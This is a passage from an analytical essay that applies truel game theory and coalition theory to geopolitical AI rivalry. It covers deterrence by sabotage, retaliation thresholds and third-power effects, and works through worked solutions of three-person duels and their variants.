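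Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence, and that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. They note that no one has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has never specified exactly what would provoke which response. Vagueness can make a rival cautious, but the comparison is limited because a blackout happens on a particular day and everyone notices it, while the automation of research might show up only as a rising percentage in an intelligence report.

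Even a perfectly timed attack might do too little damage. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim could rebuild, move its training elsewhere, or spread it across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that such precautions take time and money that would otherwise go into AI, so the threat of attack slows a project even if no one carries it out. This seems right, but it leaves open whether sabotage could ever remove a rival from the race rather than only slow it down.

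RAND researchers prefer to make attacks less effective. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend a more resilient American AI industry. Mazarr would combine dispersed, protected facilities with formal promises by both countries not to attack each other's AI progress. In a truel, this would amount to lowering the accuracy of anyone firing at the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that rivals could see heavy protection as a sign that a country was preparing to race. Partial protection could also be dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that if AI projects became immune to covert sabotage and cyberattack, deterrence would depend entirely on missiles, because the earlier steps on the escalation ladder would no longer work.

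The victim's ability to retaliate is perhaps the greatest departure from the truel. Wildeford and Delaney recall that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the decision to launch a first strike on a nuclear rival. Striking is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

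(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

where *π* is the chance of destroying the rival's arsenal before it can retaliate, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the cost of the attempt. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, the prize must exceed about 12 when *π* is 0.9, and 102 when *π* is 0.5.

Bombing a data centre is different because even a successful attack leaves the missiles intact. If *π* now stands for the chance of wrecking the AI programme, and retaliation follows in any case, the threshold becomes (*I* + *D*) / *π*. With a 90% chance of success, the prize must exceed about 112, roughly nine times the earlier figure. Retaliation would not be certain, however, and might be mild. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that American strategy has a gap here and suggests committing in advance to responses such as sanctions and diplomatic penalties.

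*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that the winner of a race to human-level AI would face no such retaliation, because it would dominate its rivals in every field. If so, the truel's assumption that a target cannot hit back fits winning the race better than it fits sabotage. Delaney doubts that even the winner would be safe from retaliation, because some nuclear weapons might survive anything an early superintelligence could do to them.

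### What a third player changes

Most of this debate concerns two countries, and MIRI explicitly leaves third-party deterrers aside. Adding a third player gives the victim of an unexplained attack two obvious suspects instead of one. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because sabotage stops a project no matter who carried it out. But the victim still needs to know whom to punish, and Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to make it easier to imitate another country's methods.

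Suppose the United States discovers sabotage and has narrowed the suspects to China and Russia. Its analysts think China was three times as likely as Russia to have been able to do it, but Russia was twice as likely to have been willing. The odds are three to two that China did it. If Washington retaliates against China, it has a 40% chance of punishing an innocent country, but if it waits for proof, the real attacker may escape.

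Russia could plausibly be willing to sabotage American AI. Delaney suggests that it may have more reason to do so than China, because it cannot otherwise compete. A weak third power could even attack one leader hoping that the victim would blame the other. The wrongly suspected leader would then have a strong reason to help the victim find the culprit, which it would not have in a two-player rivalry.

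A third player also benefits from an attack without sharing the risk. Suppose A is six months ahead of B and eighteen months ahead of C. If B sets A back by a year, B takes the lead and C is only six months behind A. If A then retaliates and sets B back by a year, A is ahead again, but C has drawn level with B without doing anything. B should foresee this and prefer that C take the risk of attacking A. Each may wait for the other, so a leader with two rivals could be safer from sabotage than a leader with one.

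The same problem could arise without any sabotage. MAIM's supporters hope that the threat of sabotage will lead the United States and China to slow down together, but a third power outside the agreement could keep going. With only a small share of the world's compute, it would not catch up quickly, but a pause of many years might give it enough time.

In a truel, it seems best to count an act as a shot only if it could disable a rival, and to give such shots low accuracies. Export controls are better treated as changes in a player's strength between turns. If they were counted as shots, it would be hard to explain why China is still in second place after four years of export controls. The table compares each act with the truel's assumptions.

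| Act | Hits only the chosen target? | Known odds? | Seen by all? | Costs only a turn? | Target unable to hit back? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Mostly, though licensing burdens others | Partly, from experience since 2022 | Yes | No, sellers lose revenue | No | Wounds; could disable if nearly total for years |
| Cutting off minerals | No, other buyers suffer | No | Yes | No, exporters lose sales | No | Wounds |
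| Cutting off equipment | Yes, if licences single out one buyer | No | Yes | No, suppliers lose sales | No | Wounds; could disable over several years |
| Cutting off access to models | Not reliably | Fairly well, where the target has no alternative | Yes | No, developers lose customers | Depends on what the target supplies | Slight wound to China; could disable a dependent third power |
| Cyber sabotage of training | Usually | No | No | Only if nobody traces it | No | Wounds |
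| Physical attack on data centres | No, customers and host countries suffer | No | The damage is, the intention may not be | No, it risks war | No | Wounds a power with many sites; could disable one with few |

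## Solving the three-person duel

We can calculate each player's chance of being the last one standing in a truel from the three players' accuracies. Working through the short calculations by hand shows where the weakest player's advantage comes from and when it disappears. The accuracies in this section are made up, and most are far higher than anyone should assign to sabotage or an embargo.

Hubert Phillips, a British puzzle-setter, published a version of the problem in 1937. Clark Kinnaird included another, in which players fire in a fixed order, in his 1946 *Encyclopedia of Puzzles and Pastimes*. Two years later, H. D. Larsen restated the problem as a dart game in the *American Mathematical Monthly*, and Leo Moser solved it. In his 1954 essay *Does the Fittest Necessarily Survive?*, Martin Shubik chose who fires next at random, which simplifies the algebra. Marc Kilgour analyzed the main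 variants in the 1970s. In *The simultaneous truel* (1971), he had all three players fire at once and found that in many cases the only equilibrium made the worst shot the most likely survivor. In a 1975 paper, he analyzed firing in sequence.

### The rules and the final duel

The standard assumptions still hold, including known accuracies and no pacts. A player's accuracy is also the same against either opponent, one player fires at a time, and ammunition never runs out. Players may abstain. Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* follows the custom of having contestants fire at each other's balloons, so a player abstains by firing at the ground.

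Every truel ends in a duel between two survivors, so the duel has to be solved first. Suppose two players take turns, and the one who fires first has accuracy *x* and the other has accuracy *y*. The first shooter wins immediately with probability *x*. If the first shot misses and the reply also misses, which happens with probability (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*), the players are back where they started. The first shooter's chance of winning, *f*, therefore satisfies

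*f* = *x* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)*f*

which gives

*f* = *x* / (*x* + *y* − *xy*).

Firing first is a large advantage when the players are good shots. A player with accuracy 0.4 who faces one with accuracy 0.8 wins 45% of the time when firing first and only 9% when firing second. According to Amengual and Toral, a weaker player who fires first is the favourite if its accuracy exceeds *y*/(1 + *y*), where *y* is the opponent's accuracy. Against an opponent with accuracy 0.8, this threshold is 0.44.

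If chance picks the shooter every time, the earlier formula applies, and the player with accuracy *x* wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*).

### Random order: why the strong aim at each other

Suppose A, B and C have accuracies *a*, *b* and *c*, from highest to lowest, and each shooter is chosen at random from those still standing. For example, the accuracies might be 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. A is as likely to hit B as C, and a miss changes nothing, so A's choice of target depends only on which opponent it would rather face in the final duel. A would beat C 67% of the time and B 57% of the time, so it fires at B.

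B would have a 60% chance of winning a duel with C but only a 43% chance against A, so it fires at A to leave C as its remaining opponent. C also fires at A, because it would have a 40% chance against B and 33% against A. No player needs to guess where the others are aiming, because its better target is the same wherever they aim. The prediction is therefore more robust than many equilibrium arguments, which fail if one player misjudges another.

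While all three are standing, nobody aims at C. A's hits remove B, and hits by B or C remove A. B is therefore the first to fall with probability *a*/(*a* + *b* + *c*), and A is the first to fall with probability (*b* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + *c*). In the example, these probabilities are 44% and 56%. A can win only if B falls first and A then beats C. B can win only if A falls first and B then beats C. C is in the final duel whatever happens. Write *s* for the sum of the three accuracies. Multiplying the probabilities along each path then gives these chances of winning:

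- for A, *a*² / [*s*(*a* + *c*)]
- for B, *b*/*s*
- for C, *c*(2*a* + *c*) / [*s*(*a* + *c*)].

With accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, A wins 29.6% of the time, B 33.3% and C 37.0%. The last formula in Ferguson's note misprints 2*a* + *c* as 2*a* + *b*, which would make the three chances in this example add up to about 104%. Ferguson's own figure for C requires the correct formula. *Survival of the Weakest in N-Person Duels and the Maintenance of Variation* (Archetti, 2011) derives that formula in full.

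If the players in a truel choose their targets at random, each wins in proportion to its accuracy, as Toral and Amengual show in *Distribution of winners in truel games*. A would then win 44.4% of the time, B 33.3% and C 22.2%. When each player instead aims at the best target available to it, B's chance stays exactly the same, while A's falls by 14.8 percentage points and C's rises by the same amount. For any three accuracies, B's chance is unchanged and C gains what A loses, so A would be better off if all three chose their targets at random.

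In Amengual and Toral's truel, where A, B and C have accuracies of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, C's chance of winning depends much more on where the stronger players aim than on its own choice of target. C gains at most 1.3 percentage points by aiming at A instead of B, whatever the other two do. But if A alone switched its fire from B to C, C's chance would fall from 36.2% to 21.8%.

When the shooting order is random, C also has no reason to abstain. Archetti argues that a hit on A gives C a duel with B, which is better for C than continuing the truel. C's chance in the truel is an average of its chances against A and against B, so it cannot exceed the better of the two. However, if C held its fire until one rival was eliminated, its chance in the example would fall only from 37.0% to 36.2%.

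### Fixed order: when to abstain

If the players fire in a fixed order, hitting an opponent has a serious drawback for C, because the other opponent then shoots at C. With the same accuracies, C has a 21% chance of winning the duel after hitting A and a 9% chance after hitting B.

If C abstains instead, A and B still aim at each other, for much the same reason as before, until one removes the other. The survivor has just fired, so C shoots next. C then has a 45% chance of winning against A, or 53% against B. Both are far better than C's chances after hitting either rival, so C shoots at nobody until one rival is gone.

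This turns the truel into two duels in a row. A beats B 87% of the time if A starts and 35% if B starts. If each is equally likely to start, A survives the first duel 61% of the time and B 39%. C then fires first in the second duel, against the survivor. Overall, A wins 33.2% of these truels, B 18.5% and C 48.3%.

C now wins almost half the time and A does slightly better too, so only B is worse off. C's shots at A helped B when the order was random, but in fixed order B has to deal with A alone, and if it succeeds, C gets the next shot. B should therefore object most strongly to a change from random to fixed order, although accounts of the puzzle usually focus on A and C.

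Ferguson writes that the weakest player always abstains in the fixed-order game. This is true of the example but not in general. Toral and Amengual, confirming an earlier analysis by Kilgour, consider players who fire in the order C, B, A, and find that C's best move depends on the sign of

*g* = *a*²(1 − *b*)²(1 − *c*) − *b*²*c* − *ab*(1 − *bc*).

If *g* is negative, C should abstain. If *g* is positive, C should fire at A.

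One reason for C to fire at A is that B may be too poor a shot to deal with A alone. Suppose A never misses, B has accuracy 0.3 and C has 0.2. If C abstains and B misses, A will remove B, and C will get only one shot at A before A removes C as well. Waiting gives C about a 28% chance of survival, whereas hitting A would give it a 32% chance against B, so C should help B by firing at A.

C should also fire if all three accuracies are low. If the accuracies in the main example were divided by ten, to 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04, hitting A would leave C with a 38.5% chance against B, even with B firing next, while waiting would give C about a 37% chance. When most shots miss, shooting first gives little advantage, and the game comes close to the random-order truel, in which C fires whenever it can. The famous advice that the weakest player should abstain therefore depends on the players being good shots.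 The low-accuracy case is probably more relevant for AI, if disabling shots really do have low accuracies.

### How strong the weakest player must be

C owes its advantage to the other two being busy with each other, but it still has to win the final duel. The formulas for random order show how good a shot it needs to be. C is likelier to win than A if *c*(2*a* + *c*) is greater than *a*². Adding *a*² to both sides turns this into (*a* + *c*)² > 2*a*², so the condition is

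*c*/*a* > √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

If B is more accurate, A is more likely to be eliminated first, but A's and C's chances of winning fall in the same proportion, so the ratio between them doesn't depend on B's accuracy.

C must also beat B to be the favourite, which requires *c*(2*a* + *c*) to exceed *b*(*a* + *c*). Dividing through by *a*² and writing *β* for *b*/*a* gives a quadratic in *c*/*a*, and solving it gives

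*c*/*a* > [√(4 + *β*²) − (2 − *β*)] / 2.

When B is three-quarters as accurate as A, this threshold is 0.44. It rises to 0.55 when B is nine-tenths as accurate and approaches 0.62 as B's accuracy nears A's. If B has less than about 71% of A's accuracy, A is harder to overtake than B, and the first threshold applies.

In the main example, C is half as accurate as A, and that ratio is above both thresholds. If C's accuracy falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the others' stay the same, C is only a quarter as accurate as A and comes last under either order of firing.

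| Accuracies of A, B and C | Order of firing | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | Random | 29.6% | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | Fixed, C abstains | 33.2% | 18.5% | 48.3% |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 | Random | 40.0% | 37.5% | 22.5% |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 | Fixed, C abstains | 46.4% | 27.6% | 26.0% |

In both halves of the table, A and B aim only at each other and C always reaches the final duel, but in the lower half C loses that duel too often. The leaders' preoccupation with each other therefore shows, at most, that a weak third power will survive the first round, not that it will be safe afterward.

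When the two leaders have accuracies of 0.8 and 0.6, C becomes the favourite in random order once its accuracy passes about 0.35. In fixed order, with A and B equally likely to start, the threshold is about 0.31. The random-order thresholds depend only on the ratios between the three accuracies, while the fixed-order thresholds also depend on their absolute levels, because these determine how valuable the first shot is.

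The weakest-survives result is less common than its fame suggests. If we draw three accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and apply the random-order formulas, the best shot is the favourite in about 52% of cases, the worst in 28% and the middle one in 19%. On Amengual and Toral's map of the possible accuracies, the best shot is also the favourite over the largest area. When the players fire in a fixed order, from worst to best, that area shrinks considerably and the worst shot's grows.

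Archetti's work on evolving populations considers a strong player facing two weaker, equally accurate players who both aim at it. The strong player has a better than one-in-three chance of winning only if it is more than twice as accurate as each of them. At 0.8 against two players at 0.4, all three have the same chance. Archetti uses this to explain why small improvements in fighting ability might not spread through a population that fights in threes, because a slightly stronger animal attracts two attackers and its extra ability is too small to make up for that.

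### The penalty for being the best shot

When the players fire in random order, a player's chance of winning drops suddenly when it becomes the most accurate of the three. Suppose A's accuracy is 0.80, B's is 0.79 and C's is 0.40. A wins 26.8% of the time, B 39.7% and C 33.5%. A and B are almost equally accurate, but two opponents aim at A and only one aims at B. If A's accuracy fell to 0.78, C would aim at B instead, and A's chance of winning would rise to 39.6%.

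This makes the model hard to use when the two leaders are close. An analyst who misjudged A's accuracy by two points would name the wrong player as the main target and get both leaders' chances badly wrong. The players could make the same mistake, since in practice they would have only estimates. A government that believed this model would also have some reason to conceal its best capabilities or exaggerate a rival's.

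*Static Nuel Games with Terminal Payoff* (2024) has a starker example of a player being hurt by its own strength. When two of the players never miss, the third player's chance of winning falls steadily as its accuracy rises from 0.5 to 1, no matter who fires first.

Ferguson asks what accuracies players would choose if they could pick them before a random-order truel. They choose one after another, each seeing the earlier choices, and no two may choose the same number. In equilibrium, the first player chooses 0.5, the second chooses 1, and the third chooses a number just below 0.5. Their chances of winning are about 25%, 33% and 42%, so the last to choose has the best chance despite being the least accurate. The first player doesn't go above 0.5 because the other two would then each choose slightly lower numbers and both shoot at the first player, whose chance of winning would be only about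 one in six.

Poor marksmanship is not an asset in itself. Toral and Amengual imagine a long competition in which players with accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1 meet in random groups of three. When the firing order is random, the players who never miss win most often. A player with accuracy 0.4 does well against opponents with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.6, but it will also meet many weaker players, and then both opponents may aim at it. When the order is fixed, with the weakest firing first, the most successful accuracy is about 0.57, so a moderately good shot still does better than a very bad one.

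The rule of aiming at the strongest opponent can also fail when there are more than three players. *Static Nuel Games with Terminal Payoff* describes a four-player game in which one player does best to fire at the weakest opponent. Removing the weakest makes the shooter the poorest shot of the remaining three, and it then wins 66% of the time. Removing a stronger opponent would instead leave it the second-best shot in a truel, with a player who never misses about to fire. Adding a fourth AI power to a three-player model could therefore change which rival each of the others should target, even if the newcomer was the weakest.

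## Checking which rules let the weakest player survive

The truels solved so far share some rules that a real rivalry may not follow. One player fires at a time, ammunition never runs out, a target cannot fire back, and a player gains nothing unless it is the only survivor. Changing just one of these rules can strengthen the weakest player's position, give the strongest the advantage, or leave all three dead.

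### Perfect shots, rounds and ammunition

If nobody ever misses and the players fire in a fixed order, a player who shoots one opponent becomes the other's next target. Nobody wants to fire first, so all three may hold fire indefinitely. *Truel in the Sun* (2020) reports this result from a 1997 article by Kilgour and Steven Brams, who found that unlimited ammunition can leave more than one player alive. *On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel* (2023) quotes a similar remark by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, that a player who passes gives an opponent no reason to shoot back. Knuth argued in 1973 that passing is optimal for everyone only when there are exactly three players. Chow called this argument unsatisfactory in a 1996 newsgroup post, *Archive discussion*.

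If each player has one bullet, the first player should normally fire into the air. The second player then shoots the third, who is now the only threat, and two players survive. If the first player shot someone instead, the remaining player would shoot the first.

A known last round can also remove the weakest player's protection when accuracies differ. The last player to fire in the last round has no later duel to prepare for, so it has no reason to pick the stronger target.

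For players to hold back, they must also gain something from surviving together. *Quantum two and three person duels* gives each player a positive payoff if all three survive, though never more than the payoff for surviving with only one other player. In the previous section's truels, players gained nothing from shared survival, so they had to fight.

If A, B and C have accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and any shot starts a random-order fight to the finish, A would win 59% of the time by striking first, B 49% and C 38%. Each will hold fire only if it values coexistence at more than that fraction of an outright win. A is therefore the hardest to restrain, although it has the worst chance once a fight is under way. If all three accuracies were a tenth as high, the figures would be 33%, 35% and 37%. Peace is easier to keep when most shots miss, but C then has the most to gain from striking first.

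### A preference for one opponent

*Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels* (Bossert, Brams and Kilgour, 2000) analyzes players who never miss and who each dislike one opponent more than the other. Each player wants above all to survive, and then wants as few opponents as possible to survive. If only one opponent survives, the player prefers that it be the one it dislikes less. The number of rounds is fixed and known.

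When the players fire in sequence over several rounds, exactly one survives. The remaining opponent will shoot anyone who fires early, so firing amounts to choosing which opponent wins. Reasoning back from the last round, at least one player can see that it will die anyway, so it shoots the opponent it dislikes more. The survivor is therefore the player that neither opponent most wants to eliminate, if there is one. If A most wants to eliminate B, B most wants to eliminate C, and C most wants to eliminate A, the winner depends on the firing order and sometimes on whether the number of rounds is odd or even.

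When the players shoot one at a time for a single round, two survive in most cases. The exception is when both later players most want the first one gone. In that case, the first player can't save itself by firing into the air, because the second will let the third shoot it. It can only choose which opponent outlives it, so it shoots the one it dislikes more, and the remaining opponent then shoots the first player.

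All three players are equally good shots in these results, so weakness doesn't explain them. If Washington and Beijing each most wanted the other gone, a third power would benefit in the same way however strong it was. But a weak player can suffer if a stronger one most wants it gone. In the random-order truel with accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 for A, B and C, suppose A dislikes C so much that it aims at C instead of B. A's chance of winning falls by about four percentage points, from 29.6% to 25.4%, while C's falls by about fifteen, from 37.0% to 22.2%.

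### Simultaneous fire and enforceable restraint

If three players who never miss fire at once, and each shoots a different player, everyone dies. A single round may have another equilibrium, in which two players shoot each other and the third, whom neither most wants to eliminate, fires into the air.

With several rounds, Bossert and colleagues find that nobody survives in any equilibrium. Two players left alone would both fire, because whatever one does, the other does better by firing. This also rules out a lone survivor. If two players were going to shoot each other, either could hold its fire and die, leaving its killer and the third player to destroy each other in the next round. It would prefer that to one opponent surviving. The result depends on players caring how many rivals outlive them. If they didn't, the least disliked player could still be the sole survivor.

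The prediction that nobody survives also depends on the players coordinating, as Bossert and colleagues point out. If each player picked one of its two opponents at random, there would be eight equally likely patterns of fire. Only two of these form a circle in which everyone is shot, so one player would survive three times out of four.

All three players would do better by agreeing not to shoot. Bossert and colleagues treat an outcome as stable under enforceable agreements if no player can secure a better result by breaking away, and no pair can secure one for both of its members. By this test, an agreement by all three to hold fire is always stable in a simultaneous truel. If two players attack the third, it can shoot one of them at the same time, so they cannot be sure that both will live. In a sequential truel, the first player and a partner can remove the third before it has a turn,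 so an agreement among all three is not stable.

The table gives the number of survivors when nobody ever misses. The last column covers both meanings of "secure" in the analysis. A breakaway group may have to guarantee its gain whatever the others do, or it may be enough that the others cannot prevent it.

| Order of fire | Rounds | Without agreements | With enforceable agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
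| Sequential | One | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Sequential | Several | 1 | 1, or no stable outcome |
| Simultaneous | One | 0 or 1 | 3; on the first meaning, sometimes also 1 |
| Simultaneous | Several | 0 | 3; on the first meaning, sometimes also 1 |

Restraint might survive even without enforcement. Bossert and colleagues argue that a lone defector in an early round gains little, because it then faces a duel that kills both survivors. This argument is persuasive while many rounds remain, but a player who defects in the last round faces no duel afterward. An agreement with a known end date is therefore weakest near the end, and players who foresee this may break it sooner.

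### How the strongest player can come out ahead

Kilgour and Brams listed the weakness of the best marksman among the most robust findings about truels. That finding now looks less robust, because game theorists have found an equilibrium of the fixed-order truel in which the best marksman wins most of the time.

Suppose A never misses, B has accuracy 0.9 and C has 0.8. They fire in the order B, A, C, and if all three pass in a row, the truel ends and everyone gets nothing. In the usual equilibrium, B fires at A immediately. C then gets the first shot in the final duel whether or not B hits, because A is certain to kill B if B misses.

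In the other equilibrium, B and A both pass. C would get nothing by passing too, so it has to shoot. It aims at B 82% of the time and at A 18%. If C hits B, A shoots C and wins. If C hits A, B fires first in a duel with C. If C misses A, B passes again and C faces the same choice. If C misses B, B fires at A about 45% of the time and otherwise passes.

| Equilibrium | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
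| B fires at A at once | 2.0% | 16.5% | 81.5% |
| B and A pass, forcing C to shoot | 75.3% | 16.5% | 8.2% |

C often aims at B, even though hitting B means certain death for C, because a miss may provoke B into attacking A. C would then be in the same position as in the usual equilibrium. A passes because it expects C to attack B. In effect, the two stronger players are colluding against C without any agreement.

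The theory shows that A can do very well if B colludes, but B gains nothing from colluding. B's chance of winning is 16.5% whether it passes on its first turn, fires at A, or chooses between the two at random, so there is a range of equilibria between the two rows.

The construction needs several other assumptions:

- Both stronger players move before C.
- Shared survival is worth nothing, so C cannot simply wait.
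- Everyone sees who fired at whom, because B's reply depends on whom C attacked.
- Players can randomise and can base their moves on what happened earlier. Earlier analyses usually assumed that a player in the same position always does the same thing.
- A never misses or hardly ever does, and C is a fairly good shot. An accuracy above 0.5 is enough.

The first assumption is unnecessary if the truel no longer ends after three passes and only passing forever counts as peace. An equilibrium of this kind then exists for any firing order, provided C is accurate enough. This result would still be hard to apply to sabotage between AI powers, which is often covert and rarely close to certain to succeed.

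### Return fire and stray shots

Archetti changes the truel so that an attack starts a fight in which both players can hit each other. This should hurt C, the weakest player, who usually loses fights, but it also makes A and B do more damage to each other. With accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, A survives 19.0% of truels, B 19.6% and C 39.9%, and nobody survives the other 21.5%.

With return fire, C can also be a much worse shot and still be the most likely to survive. Archetti gives an example in which A and B have accuracies of 0.9 and 0.5 and C's can be as low as 0.25. His formulas put the limit nearer 0.27, still well below the 0.37 C would need without return fire. Letting C abstain, which the model doesn't allow, would make it safer still. In the first example, C would survive 58% of the time if it could stay out until A and B had finished fighting. Retaliation alone is therefore no reason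 to reject the result that the weakest player is the most likely to survive.

A better reason is collateral damage, which Archetti models by supposing that a fixed share of successful shots hit the third player instead of the intended target. With accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, C loses its advantage when one successful shot in eight hits the wrong player, and all three then have the same chance of winning. If a quarter hit the wrong player, A wins 37.0% of the time and C 29.6%, exactly reversing the original result. Most ways of disabling an AI programme would harm bystanders, so this threshold could matter more than small differences in accuracy.

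### Simulations and experiments

Most tests of the truel are simulations, which show what follows from a strategy but not whether anyone would adopt it. Dorraki and colleagues simulated a fixed-order truel in which the weakest player fired first and the strongest never missed. They varied the other two accuracies in steps of 0.001 and ran a million truels for each combination. The weakest player did best over a much larger range of accuracies when it abstained than when it fired at the strongest opponent, and over a narrow range when it chose targets at random.

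For instance, if B has accuracy 0.5 and C has 0.3, C wins 38% of the time by abstaining, 34% by firing at A and 30% by firing at random. C is the most likely winner only if it abstains. A weak player may lose its advantage simply because it cannot tell which rival is stronger and so fires at random.

In Archetti's evolutionary model, individuals meet at random in groups of three, and those who win more often become more common. If every contest is a truel, the weakest type takes over the population when it is more than half as accurate as each of the others. If some contests are duels, the outcome also depends on the share that are truels. With accuracies of 1, 0.9 and 0.8, Archetti's conditions imply that the strongest type takes over if fewer than about 16% of contests are truels, and the weakest takes over if more than about 32% are. For most values in between, the three types rise and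 fall in cycles that can last thousands of generations.

Archetti compares the theory with studies of red deer, in which stags tend to pick fights with those just below them in rank. His rule for contests among four or more players predicts this. The deer studies only weakly support his three-player result, because the rule for three players is different and he had no data on three-way fights.

Survival also depends on which players can fight each other. In *The good, the bad, the well-connected*, Wegener and Mutlu (2021) simulated truels on a scale-free network, where a few members have many links and most have few. Players fought only their neighbours and aimed at the strongest opponent of another type. The strongest types survived more often, the reverse of what happens when three isolated players meet.

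Psychologists at Michigan State University ran truels with human players around 1970. Cole (1970), in *Uelative Conflict*, used them to test a model he had proposed with James Phillips the year before. He studied how the payoff, the distribution of strength and the possibility of alliances affected cooperation in conflicts where at most one participant could gain and possibly none would. Hartman (1970), in *Development and Test of a Model of Conflict in a Truel*, found mainly that the groups preferred two types of power structure. This is evidence about how people want strength to be distributed, but not about whether the weakest player outlives the others. Cole, Phillips and Hartman published a further test of a model of decisions in intense conflict in 1977.

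### A checklist for real rivalries

An analyst should first confirm that the two stronger players are fighting each other. *When the Weak Survives* applies the truel to Ethiopia, Eritrea and the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), the weakest of the three. It concludes that the TPLF is extremely unlikely to survive as long as Ethiopia and Eritrea are at peace with each other.

| Rule | What to observe before relying on the weakest-survives result |
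|---|---|
| Order of fire | Whether targets can strike back before an attack takes effect. If they can and attacks seldom miss, all three may be destroyed. |
| Number of rounds | Whether the players expect the contest to continue after the next move. If they see a finish line, the strong have less reason to spare the weak. |
| Ammunition | Whether each player can attack repeatedly. A player that has used its only means of attack is no longer a threat, whatever its strength. |
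| Abstaining | Whether the weakest can stay out at no cost, and whether the others can see that it has. If waiting costs it everything, the others may force it to act. |
| Accuracy | Whether the weakest has a realistic chance in the final duel, and whether everyone agrees on who is strongest. |
| Preference | Whether each leader most wants the other leader gone. A grudge against the weakest can cancel its advantage. |
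| Value of coexistence | Whether the players would accept a world with rivals in it. If they would, there may be no fight for the weakest to profit from. |
| Agreements | Whether the two strongest can verify and enforce a pact against the weakest. |
| Collateral damage | How often attacks on one leader also disable the weakest. One in eight may be too many. |
| Three-way contact | Whether all three can attack one another, and whether most disputes involve all three. In separate two-sided disputes, strength usually wins. |

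## Predicting which two will side against the third

Most of the truels above rule out pacts. Coalition theorists allow them and try to predict which two players will form one. The sociologists Caplow and Gamson both start from how strength is distributed, but Caplow assumes that players want to control one another, while Gamson assumes that they want a share of a prize.

### Caplow's eight types

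Caplow published his theory in 1956 and added two overlooked cases in 1959. Shenoy lists its four assumptions:

- A stronger member of a triad can control a weaker one, and will try to.
- Each member would rather control two others than one, and one rather than none.
- The strength of a coalition is the sum of its members' strengths.
- A stronger member who tries to force a weaker one into a bad alliance will provoke an alliance against itself.

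To apply these assumptions, Shenoy counts how many others each player controls. In a winning pair, the stronger partner controls both other players, the weaker partner controls only the outsider, and the outsider controls nobody. A player who is stronger than the other two combined controls both without an ally.

| Type | Relative strengths | Example (A–B–C) | Pair Caplow predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
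| 1 | All equal | 1–1–1 | Any |
| 2 | A strongest, B and C equal; B and C together outweigh A | 3–2–2 | BC |
| 3 | A weakest, B and C equal | 1–2–2 | AB or AC |
| 4 | B and C equal; A outweighs them together | 3–1–1 | None |
| 5 | A above B, B above C; B and C together outweigh A | 4–3–2 | AC or BC |
| 6 | A above B, B above C; A outweighs them together | 4–2–1 | None |
| 7 | A above B, B above C; B and C together equal A | 3–2–1 | AB or AC |
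| 8 | B and C equal; together they equal A | 2–1–1 | AB or AC |

At 1–2–2, B and C compete to ally with A, the weakest player. If B allies with C, it controls only A, because B and C are equals, but if it allies with A, it controls both of the others. The same is true for C. A controls one player if it joins either of them and nobody if it stays out, so it will accept either.

At 4–2–1, A already controls both B and C. Their combined three points can't beat A's four, and A gains nothing by taking a partner, so no coalition forms unless B or C can offer A some outside inducement. Caplow thought only C had a reason to try, because B was already superior to C. Shenoy considers this a mistake, since B controls no one and is dominated by A just as C is. The disagreement would matter to a real second-ranked power deciding whether to offer a dominant leader an inducement to ally with it.

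At 3–2–1, B and C together can match A but not beat it, so they could stop A from dominating them but could not take control themselves. If either joins A instead, the pair wins and the new partner controls the player left outside. Caplow therefore predicts AB or AC. Motin's example of powers with nine, six and three points has the same ratio. But the prediction depends on players wanting control. A state that only wanted to be safe might settle for a stalemate, and then B and C would have good reason to combine.

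### Strengths of 4, 3 and 2

When the players' strengths are 4, 3 and 2, any two can beat the third. For each pairing, the table gives the number of others each player controls, followed by its share of the prize if the partners divide it in proportion to their strengths.

| Pair | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | Controls 2, gets 57% | Controls 1, gets 43% | Nothing |
| AC | Controls 2, gets 67% | Nothing | Controls 1, gets 33% |
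| BC | Nothing | Controls 2, gets 60% | Controls 1, gets 40% |

In Caplow's theory, A is happy with either partner. B prefers C, because with C it controls two players instead of one. C controls one player whichever partner it picks. A and B are therefore unlikely to combine, since B can do better with C and C is willing. The theory doesn't predict which partner C will choose.

In 1967 the psychologist Jerome Chertkoff added an assumption that makes BC twice as common as AC. Shenoy gets the same ratio by assuming that each pair is equally likely to form first, but that B always deserts A for C when it can. BC then ends up with its own third of the cases plus the third that began as AB, while AC keeps its third.

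Gamson's 1961 theory resolves C's choice. He assumed that members of a coalition expect shares in proportion to what they bring, so each player should want the partner who brings the least, provided that the two can still win. A prefers C (a 67% share instead of 57% with B), B prefers C (60% instead of 43% with A), and C prefers B (40% instead of 33% with A). A pair forms only if each prefers the other, so the theory predicts that B and C will side against A.

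B and C have a combined strength of five, compared with six for A and C and seven for A and B, so BC is the winning coalition with the least combined strength. A, the strongest player, loses because it expects too large a share, whereas the strongest player in a truel loses because the others fear facing it last.

Gamson's theory agrees with Caplow's at 1–1–1, 3–2–2 and 1–2–2. As Shenoy states it, the theory doesn't cover the other four types, in which one player can win alone or belongs to every winning pair.

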